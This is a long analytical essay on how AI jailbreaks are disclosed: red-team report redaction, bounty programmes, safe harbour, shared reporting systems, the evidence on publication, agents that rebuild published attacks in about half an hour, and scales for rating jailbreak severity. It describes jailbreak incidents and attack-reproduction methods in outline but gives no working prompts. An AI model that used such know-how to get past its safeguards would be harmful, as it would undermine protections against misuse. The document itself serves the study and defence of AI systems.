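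Biologists have argued for decades about whether to publish findings that could be misused. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses a 2001 case in which Australian researchers, looking for a way to control mouse populations, reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that someone could use the result to make a smallpox virus that escaped the vaccine. Some thought the mousepox paper should never have been published, while others thought it usefully showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs.

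Lewis and colleagues would judge hazardous information by how much it adds to what is already available, so the information that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. They also consider who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm, because they could probably find it themselves. But if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, even such a fact may be worth withholding, because many of them would never find it. When the danger is uncertain, the researchers advise caution, because underestimating a catastrophic hazard is worse than overestimating it.

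Deciding what is too dangerous to publish can be hard. Experts who reviewed FAR.AI's test questions mostly agreed that those on biology, nuclear threats and hacking were clearly aimed at misuse. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where a question that states no intention can more easily have a legitimate purpose.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes how the company's researchers discovered that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The researchers worked on the problem in confidence with those companies and others for ten months, and published in the journal *Science* only after the industry had widely adopted a patch. Instead of releasing all the data and code publicly, they sorted them into tiers by hazard and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Applicants must state their identity,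 affiliation and purpose, a committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The material can be declassified once the risk has fallen. Of the government agencies and biosecurity organisations Microsoft consulted beforehand, some wanted full transparency so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted more restraint.

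### How red teams hold back details

Chatbot testers have adopted simpler versions of this. FAR.AI sent its full report to the developers before publication and released a redacted version to the public. The public version names the models that failed and counts the jailbreaks but leaves out operational details. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and "established security researchers" can request the full report by stating their organisation and intended use.

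Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, made similar choices with fewer resources. *ADVERSA* tested three leading models in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. According to the paper's ethics statement, Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts, named only general approaches that earlier papers had described, and invited researchers to ask for the rest. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the companies because, in the researcher's view, the work had uncovered no new technical flaw. But the paper lists the AI model that wrote the attacks among its public releases. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, a working tool helps unskilled people more than a description does, so releasing this one may undo much of the benefit of withholding the prompts.

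Another weakness of describing a method in outline is that it reveals the mechanism and hides the prompt, which may be the part that would soon have stopped working anyway. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, but they expected the underlying mechanism to keep working in a new form. Publishing only an outline still makes sense if the main worry is people who can copy a prompt but could not write one.

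Some organisations decide how to disclose a flaw by its category. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. It defines these as flaws that malicious people could exploit to cause concrete harm and that have a feasible technical fix. It includes universal jailbreaks but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. The policy also aims to preserve Transluce's freedom to publish. Sorting flaws this way is partly guesswork because there is no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks.

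Many researchers do not take these precautions. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024, and none reported telling a developer about a flaw before publication. About half did not discuss ethics. Advance notice mattered less for the many papers that attacked ageing models or models the researchers had trained themselves, but papers on newer commercial models did not report it either. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication.

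### What secrecy costs

People who favour restraint in publishing admit that it has drawbacks. Shevlane and Dafoe weigh only the effects of publication on deliberate misuse, leaving out scientific progress, economic growth and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. Any of these could justify publishing something that makes misuse a little easier.

Secrecy also may not last. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the rest. Trying to suppress a result late can even backfire, because, as Lewis and colleagues warn, a public dispute over whether it should have been published draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear.

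Defenders also lose out when attack details are withheld. Lent and colleagues, who accept that some attacks should stay private, found that 36% of the papers they surveyed came without usable code. They argue that criminals will always make time to rebuild an attack from a partial description, while defenders, who are short of time, may not. If that is right, a partly published attack can be worse for defenders than a fully published one.

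Lewis and colleagues describe how scientists in 2013 reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment, but this also limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, a mistake that secrecy had kept from being corrected sooner.

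Buyers are in a similar position. Lent and colleagues note that users of a flawed model need to know about the flaw to decide whether to accept the risk, and that they can often switch to another model fairly easily. A bank that never hears about a jailbreak cannot make that choice. FAR.AI's redacted report tells buyers which models failed, but they have to trust its scoring. When FAR.AI staff checked a sample of the results, the automated judge had missed about 11% of the successful jailbreaks in hacking and 33% in biology.

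## The case for open and independent testing

People who favour open testing want outsiders to be free to attack any released AI system without the developer's permission, and to tell the public what they find. Most accept a delay for repairs before anyone publishes a working attack, but they want the delay to end, and they don't want the developer alone to decide when.

### Why outsiders want to test and publish

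A jailbreak works whether or not anyone reports it, and reporting it only changes who knows. In June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN, a bounty programme that accepts jailbreaks of any company's models, wrote that it already had 11 jailbreaks when Amazon's made headlines. 0DIN benefits from making the problem look large, but if its count is even roughly right, a developer that fixed only Amazon's jailbreak would have left most of the known ones in place.

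If a tester finds a flaw, other people will probably find it too, and some of them will be criminals. Anthropic's deadline for disclosing serious bugs in ordinary software will fall to 30 days in 2027 because AI makes it more likely that others will find the same bugs (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If people like these already have a method, secrecy mainly keeps it from customers, other developers and regulators.

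Advocates also argue that developers act faster when the public is watching. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic, which runs a closed programme for biological jailbreaks and a much more open one for hacking. They think outside pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does, because Anthropic opened the hacking programme soon after the government forced Fable 5 offline. They also suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that documenting a risk creates a record that could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives developers a reason to leave private reports unanswered.

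This is decent evidence that pressure changes how companies treat reports, but not that it speeds up repairs. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a day of a private report, although that report came from a government centre already working with the company. A researcher without that relationship may have no way to make a company hurry except by threatening to publish.

The last premise is that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood red teaming, so they have a reason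 not to admit to a universal jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers and has contacts at others. He reports that the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for changes and don't guarantee that they will act.

This premise seems the hardest to dispute, because it doesn't require anyone at the company to be dishonest. It is also compatible with keeping attack methods private, since a government institute could check a developer's grading without publishing any prompts.

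### Bans and legal threats

An outsider who tries to jailbreak a commercial model usually breaks its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that the terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of this work. The companies wrote these rules to deter misuse, but the rules also let them close a researcher's account, sometimes without explanation or appeal, and even sue the researcher.

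The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's system, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning. Lost subscriptions can soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks the old credit card and email address. A company has little reason to look for problems like the one Southen found, because the people harmed are other artists, not its customers.

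Lawsuits are a more distant threat, since the paper's examples of legal action against researchers come largely from ordinary computer security, where companies have invoked American laws against unauthorised access and bypassing copyright protection. But OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking over how the newspaper had tested its model for a copyright suit.

Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved, and their evidence on researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample omits anyone the rules deterred entirely, so it can't be used to estimate how much research was lost. They noticed that research clustered on Meta's Llama models, which a tester can download and attack without an account, and on OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. If that pattern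 is general, strict enforcement reduces outside scrutiny of a model, whether or not the model is safer.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The other companies had general feedback tools or an email address.

| Developer | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
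| Anthropic | Bounty for universal biological jailbreaks | By application, up to $35,000, non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, no non-disclosure agreement, unpaid |
| Anthropic | Public form for universal biological jailbreaks, and email for other jailbreaks | No application to join a programme |
| OpenAI | Bounty for universal biological jailbreaks | By application, up to $50,000, non-disclosure agreement |
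| OpenAI | Form for reporting harmful content | Not specific to jailbreaks |
| Google | Feedback buttons in Gemini | No acknowledgement or promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from vulnerability reporting |

Companies commonly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting ordinary security flaws. Google says it does not think a disclosure programme is the right answer for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples. When they tried Gemini's feedback buttons, they could flag a bad answer but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

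The bounties handle serious reports better but restrict what participants can say. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to discuss any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic scores submissions by an internal rubric at its own discretion. OpenAI's agreement is about as broad.

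Some secrecy is justified here, because participants receive questions about biological weapons and may obtain real answers. That danger does not explain why they should stay silent after the weakness is fixed. It is also unclear whether they may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic takes the opposite approach to ordinary software flaws. In the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty, it told researchers they could report similar flaws to other organisations and promised to "never attempt to restrict such disclosures".

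Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who refuses to sign has nowhere to safely send a jailbreak concerning biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic is partly an exception, because it has a public form for universal jailbreaks that produce biological information, but the form does not cover chemical weapons. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

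### One researcher, three companies

Thomas Rivasseau, a researcher at McGill University in Canada, ran into several of these problems in the spring of 2026 while trying to warn Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about a jailbreak before publishing it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes these attempts.

Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on May 20, but received no meaningful response and found no other way to report a jailbreak. Rivasseau then emailed safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered, took a detailed report about Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and promised to pass it to the right teams.

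On May 20 Rivasseau also filled in OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content. OpenAI's support staff replied within days, received a full transcript of the attack on GPT-5.5, and forwarded the findings to the teams responsible. Google received two reports with screenshots through Gemini's feedback tool the same day and never replied.

Rivasseau held the findings back until September, about four months after the May reports, to give the companies time. That is longer than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend, so it is hard to accuse Rivasseau of rushing. This is one person's experience with three companies, and a company may act on a report without answering it. But a researcher who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company is working on a fix, so it is difficult to decide when it is safe to publish.

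Part of the trouble at Anthropic was that it published two different addresses for reporting jailbreaks. Its disclosure policy gave the user-safety address, which Rivasseau used, while the rules of its public bug bounty, as of May 7, gave another. A better-connected researcher might have learned of the second address from a friend at the company.

### The jailbreak that Pliny kept back

Many people who find jailbreaks skip the official channels and post them on social media. The best known is a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Pliny announced on X that the model had been "liberated", posting screenshots and what were supposedly its hidden system instructions. Pliny claimed to have got useful information from it on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives.

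In July, however, Pliny withheld a new jailbreak for fear that publishing it would lead to more model bans. It is unclear whether Pliny has released it since.

People who favour restraint might welcome this, because fewer criminals will see the method. But Pliny's stated worry was how governments would respond, and the same worry could discourage confidential reports too. Amazon had published nothing about its jailbreak of Fable 5, and the government still forced the model offline. A tester who wants a model to stay available now has a reason to tell nobody, including the developer, which would leave the flaw open to anyone else who finds it.

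### Safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Computer security firms already make a version of this promise. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

Under the legal half of the proposal, a company would commit not to bring claims against researchers who follow its published disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid damaging systems or accessing other people's data. The protection would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids the model to produce, so it would include jailbreaks as well as traditional security flaws. It would not cover crimes, such as generating certain images in places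 where that is illegal whatever the purpose. Only a government can make an exception for that.

The technical half deals with account bans, which are more likely than lawsuits. A company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give each institution its own access keys, so that it could trace any misuse to the institution responsible. Alternatively, it could keep suspending accounts but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers, and reinstate people who were doing genuine research.

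Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that the company must not have sole discretion over who counts as acting in good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although the researchers thought its scope was still ambiguous. Anthropic changed less. In its May 2026 bounty rules, it still reserved "final and sole discretion" over good faith, wording the researchers had criticised two years earlier, and the bounty excluded jailbreaks.

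A safe harbour would have helped Southen, who lost his account, but it would have done little for Rivasseau, who reported no ban and mainly needed someone to answer.

### Shared reporting

Several of the same researchers have since worked on that problem. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The recipients rarely pass a report on to other affected companies, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on several models has to tell each developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

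Their alternative, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The form lists developers, coordinating bodies and databases. The reporter selects those the flaw seems to affect, and the system prepares a standard report for all of them. The team released it as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

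One of the recipients is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The university says the centre's specialists will review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue public notices about flaws. That could matter more than the convenience of a single form, because CERT/CC could make a flaw public even if Google ignored its message as it ignored Rivasseau's.

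Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each report on a common scale, warn every affected developer and relevant government body at once, and give developers a limited time to fix the problem. The researcher could then publish, and would receive credit and a bounty paid by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

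Advocates of open testing would let non-disclosure agreements cover harmful answers and complete prompts, as long as researchers could describe their work in general terms after the flaw is repaired or a waiting period ends. FAR.AI did something close to this when it released a redacted report. Advocates still disagree with people who favour secrecy, mostly about who controls the timing and whether the public learns that a model failed.

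Anthropic's HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 already meets some of these demands. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they may share the same jailbreak with other developers. Anthropic agrees with the security community that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But the programme does not pay, and Anthropic has previously warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

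### Widening the circle of testers

Other proposals would bring in more testers. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance, which has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding some of the worst failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge, and that no single company's staff can have all of it. The alliance also recruits outside specialists to work directly with Microsoft's red team.

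The gifts come with no required results, which gives the laboratories some independence, but they are small. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, the same amount OpenAI first offered for a single biological jailbreak. Microsoft also chose the recipients. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that when companies decide whom to support, well-connected researchers tend to benefit and more critical ones may not, even if nobody intends it.

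Public red teaming avoids some of this by having a government body help run the exercise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three pilots that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public partners in 2024. The first, with NIST, was open to any adult US resident and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, invent nonsensical travel plans or reveal the endings of films. For the second, organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software at a security conference. The third, with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

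The organisers argue that such events give the public a say in which harms matter and help small firms that cannot afford a red team. The organisers are probably right about everyday failures, where a tester's language and background can matter more than technical skill. The pilots are weaker evidence for testing the most dangerous capabilities, which none of the three was designed to measure. Such testing can also depend on the developer's willingness to take part. Four companies submitted products for the conference exercise, but a firm that wanted to hide problems could have declined.

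### Testers who act in bad faith

A safe harbour could attract people who call themselves researchers to attack a model without being banned. A criminal might collect dangerous answers for weeks and, if caught, say he was about to file a report.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what people do, not who they claim to be. Anyone who misuses an answer or ignores the disclosure rules loses the protection, so malicious users face the same legal risk as before. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, where a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but less well for biological weapons, because a company that later discovers a user lied cannot take the answer back. The researchers concede that telling genuine testers from malicious ones is the main difficulty with protecting testers' accounts, so they suggest approving people in advance.

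The risk also varies with what a programme gives its testers. Accepting reports from strangers gives them no new access to the model and mostly just takes staff time. Exempting an account from monitoring or weakening its safeguards is much riskier, and developers can reserve it for people they have checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes such a scheme for security professionals, with three tiers of access for different kinds of work. Qualified applicants can get a version of Anthropic's models that blocks fewer hacking requests. The programme exists to help people defend their systems, but a developer could vet jailbreak testers in much the same way.

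Vetting makes testing less open because it favours people with an employer and a reputation. A pseudonymous hacker like Pliny might not pass, or might refuse to apply. Such people could still submit their findings if a developer accepts anonymous reports, but they would be attacking the model from an ordinary account that the developer could close.

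## Whether publishing an attack helps attackers or defenders more

Researchers have found that after someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software, companies repair it sooner and criminals attack it more. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for jailbreaks, so both camps argue partly by analogy with software and partly from newer evidence about how easily people can reuse a published attack and how much they gain from it.

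### Faster patches and more attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how soon software companies patched secret and published flaws. They combined records from CERT/CC, the coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon, with those of a public database. Publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a company's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

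Advocates of open testing lack this kind of evidence for jailbreaks, and the evidence from software may not apply to them. A software company knows that its customers can see when a flaw is unpatched and can blame the company for a break-in. An AI developer may feel less pressure to fix a jailbreak, because users half expect chatbots to have them and the person who uses a jailbreak is rarely the person it harms.

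For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched data from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before anyone disclosed it. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited before disclosure. Attacks before disclosure lasted about ten months on average. Once a flaw became public, attacks using it increased, in some cases by a factor of 100,000.

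People who favour secrecy can cite that rise, but the ten months count against them, because attackers were using the flaws while defenders knew nothing about them. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm, because secret attacks mostly hit a few chosen targets who had no way to protect themselves, while many later victims could have installed a patch. Bilge and Dumitras looked only at flaws that attackers had already found, so their figures cannot show what happens when someone publishes a flaw that attackers would otherwise have missed.

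The patch itself may cause some of the later attacks. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks. A likely reason is that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack users who haven't updated.

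Closed AI models largely avoid this problem, because attackers don't get copies of the old and new classifiers to compare. For that model, publishing a jailbreak after the developer has blocked it should therefore be safer than publishing a software flaw after a patch.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret gains little if attackers will soon find it anyway. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND tried to estimate how soon that happens. They had information on more than 200 exploits for secret flaws. The exploits remained usable for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile like this one.

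Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) arrived at a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of the more than 4,300 flaws in their data set within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days, but only slightly above 21% within 120 days. Most of the duplicates in those 120 days therefore appeared in the first 60.

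The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND's exploits came from skilled people who had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss, and its estimate leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports of flaws in popular software that many people were inspecting. A jailbreak of a popular chatbot seems closer to the flaws Herr and colleagues counted, since millions of people can look for one and share ideas online. But a jailbreak that takes a specialist team several days to find may be more like RAND's exploits.

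Both estimates also predate AI that can find flaws on its own. Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadline for ordinary software because of such AI. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that AI is driving the cost of finding flaws towards zero, while people still have to check, approve and install each repair. It cites a projection of about 66,000 newly catalogued software flaws in 2026. If the essay is right, keeping a flaw secret will protect users for less time than it used to, and flaws will more often be published before everyone has the repair.

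### From a paper to a working attack in half an hour

Published attacks used to be somewhat hard to reuse, because someone had to understand the paper and write the code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do that work. One agent reads a paper and writes a plan, a second writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan line by line. The system then runs the attack under conditions matched to the paper's and compares the success rates. If the new version falls more than ten percentage points short, another agent looks for the cause and tries to fix it.

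The researchers reproduced 30 published jailbreaks this way, in 28.2 minutes each on average, without anyone writing the code by hand. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported, but this average understates the differences because results that were too high cancelled out results that were too low. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the largest were 16 points below the paper's figure and 20 above it. Only two of the 30 attacks fell short by more than ten points.

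For eight of the attacks, the agents worked from the paper's text alone, without the original researchers' code. Researchers who publish a full description of an attack therefore get less protection from withholding the code. The result also weakens the complaint by Lent and colleagues that missing code hurts defenders most because they lack the time to rebuild it. A developer can now build an attack from a new paper within hours and test its own model with it, but a criminal with similar tools can build the same attack just as quickly.

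These results don't show that agents can rebuild any attack from any description. Fang and colleagues considered only papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of harmful requests. Many of the papers also contained the wording of their prompts, which the planning agent copied exactly. A redacted report like FAR.AI's would give such a system much less information. But the agents ran on models from late 2025, and newer ones would probably need less help.

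Agents may also improve on the attacks they read about. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent started from published attack methods and produced new ones that outperformed them.

An attack with a high success rate does not always give the attacker useful answers. Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own definition of success, and some of those definitions are generous. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which describes a similar effort to turn jailbreak papers into reusable tests, cites earlier work noting that a model that stops refusing may still give an answer too vague or wrong to be useful. Fast reproduction therefore helps a developer decide which attacks to worry about first, but somebody still has to read the answers to judge whether they would help an attacker.

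If attackers and defenders can both rebuild an attack within the hour, the time the developer takes to block it matters most. Publishing an attack before the developer blocks it has become more dangerous, because fewer readers need to know how to code to use it. Once the fix is in place, publishing is more useful to other developers than it used to be, because they can quickly check whether their own models share the weakness.

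### What a jailbreak adds when other models answer anyway

A published jailbreak does little harm if its readers could already get the same answers elsewhere. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, compared how readily six models help with hacking. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company gave the models 1,849 human-written requests in September 2026. The requests covered eight kinds of attack and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

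The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such answers to 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that when a frontier model refuses to explain a common security tool, the developer who asked loses help, while an attacker uses a more permissive model.

Scale sells red teaming to frontier laboratories, businesses and governments, so it profits when customers believe that models vary widely and need testing. It also has reason to avoid embarrassing the laboratories it works for. The comparison would be more convincing from someone without those interests, but the gap between 44% and under 1% is too large to come from small scoring choices.

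However, it measures whether a model is willing to help, and attackers also need a model that can do the task. An open-weight model may agree to write a program that doesn't work, or find only flaws that any scanner would catch. Scale's judge checked that an answer was specific enough to act on, but didn't try it. A jailbreak of a frontier model helps attackers most on tasks that the open-weight model attempts and gets wrong. It adds almost nothing on easier tasks, as Anthropic found when less capable models reproduced the contents of Amazon's report.

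*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a project of an industry consortium, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time even without a jailbreak and 18.65% of the time with one, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that the researchers call the "resilience gap".

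Smaller models accounted for most of the increase. The three with no more than 31 billion parameters had an average increase of about 21 points. If the overall average counts each model equally, the five larger ones must have had an average increase of roughly zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before. Some may have resisted the attacks, while others may have failed to understand the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. On average, known jailbreaks had much less effect on these larger models than the success rates in jailbreak papers might suggest. But the test included few models, and its AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, so the results don't show that known jailbreaks are useless against large open-weight models.

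Maple and colleagues took their attacks from published papers and other people's reports, but they withheld the exact attacks and reserve the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This may be sensible even for known techniques, because a tested and sorted collection saves attackers from having to find out which ones still work.

The harm from publishing a jailbreak also depends on what it would cost attackers to develop one themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the tests described earlier, puts the cost of reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each. Publishing a new jailbreak of either model saves a skilled attacker at most a few hundred dollars, though it may give a beginner something they could not have made themselves. Publishing a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two models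 that held up in the same tests, would do much more harm because attackers have no cheap substitute.

If open-weight models already provide most of the dangerous help, as this defense of publication assumes, then keeping jailbreaks private achieves little, but so do the safeguards that red teams attack. It makes more sense to accept both conclusions for basic hacking questions and neither for the most dangerous tasks, where a frontier model can do something that no freely available model can.

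### Putting a number on severity

To apply that distinction to a particular jailbreak, people need an agreed way to rate its severity. Computer security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic borrowed the idea for the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it drafted after Fable 5's return. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

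A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the score falls.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
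- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. They might raise it if one answer is dangerous enough by itself, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another open flaw would make it worse.

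Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell today. The reviewer first scores capability gain by asking what else could find the flaw. Every scanner can, so the score is zero. Under the draft's rules, the scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it is public and works on the first try.

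If the same jailbreak had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have, its capability gain would be well above zero. The reviewer would then score the other three axes. The jailbreak would end up at a higher level, even though the model did the same thing in both cases, because attackers in 2021 would have gained something they could not get elsewhere. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a prompt, rated CJS-4 by Anthropic, that was shared publicly and disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

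Measuring against existing tools seems right, and it usefully lowers a jailbreak's score as open-weight models catch up. But the zero rule makes the rating depend heavily on the first axis. If a researcher demonstrates a powerful technique on easy tasks, a reviewer who looks only at the demonstration will score it zero and never ask what else the technique could do. Anthropic also wrote the draft just after a dispute in which its main defence was that other models could do the same. By that standard, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0.

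0DIN, the bounty programme run by Mozilla, takes a different approach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of forbidden subjects it works for, and *F* is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's own example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and the answers average 80% for quality. The terms in the brackets come to 0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.695, so the score is 6.95.

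The formula has no term for what attackers could already do. One of 0DIN's standard tests measures how closely a model reproduces the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, which anyone can buy. Others concern illegal drugs, nerve agents and anthrax. 0DIN does require a jailbreak to work on at least one model outside a short list of those it considers too willing to answer, which is a crude way to account for what is already available.

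The formula also favours attacks that work on many models over those that break a single strong one. For example, a jailbreak that works only on one leading model but gives perfect answers on every subject scores about 6.5 against 0DIN's full list of 5 companies and 31 models, slightly less than the example above. On Anthropic's scale it could easily be critical. Each result suits its organisation, because 0DIN accepts jailbreaks of many companies' models while Anthropic needs to know how dangerous its own model has become.

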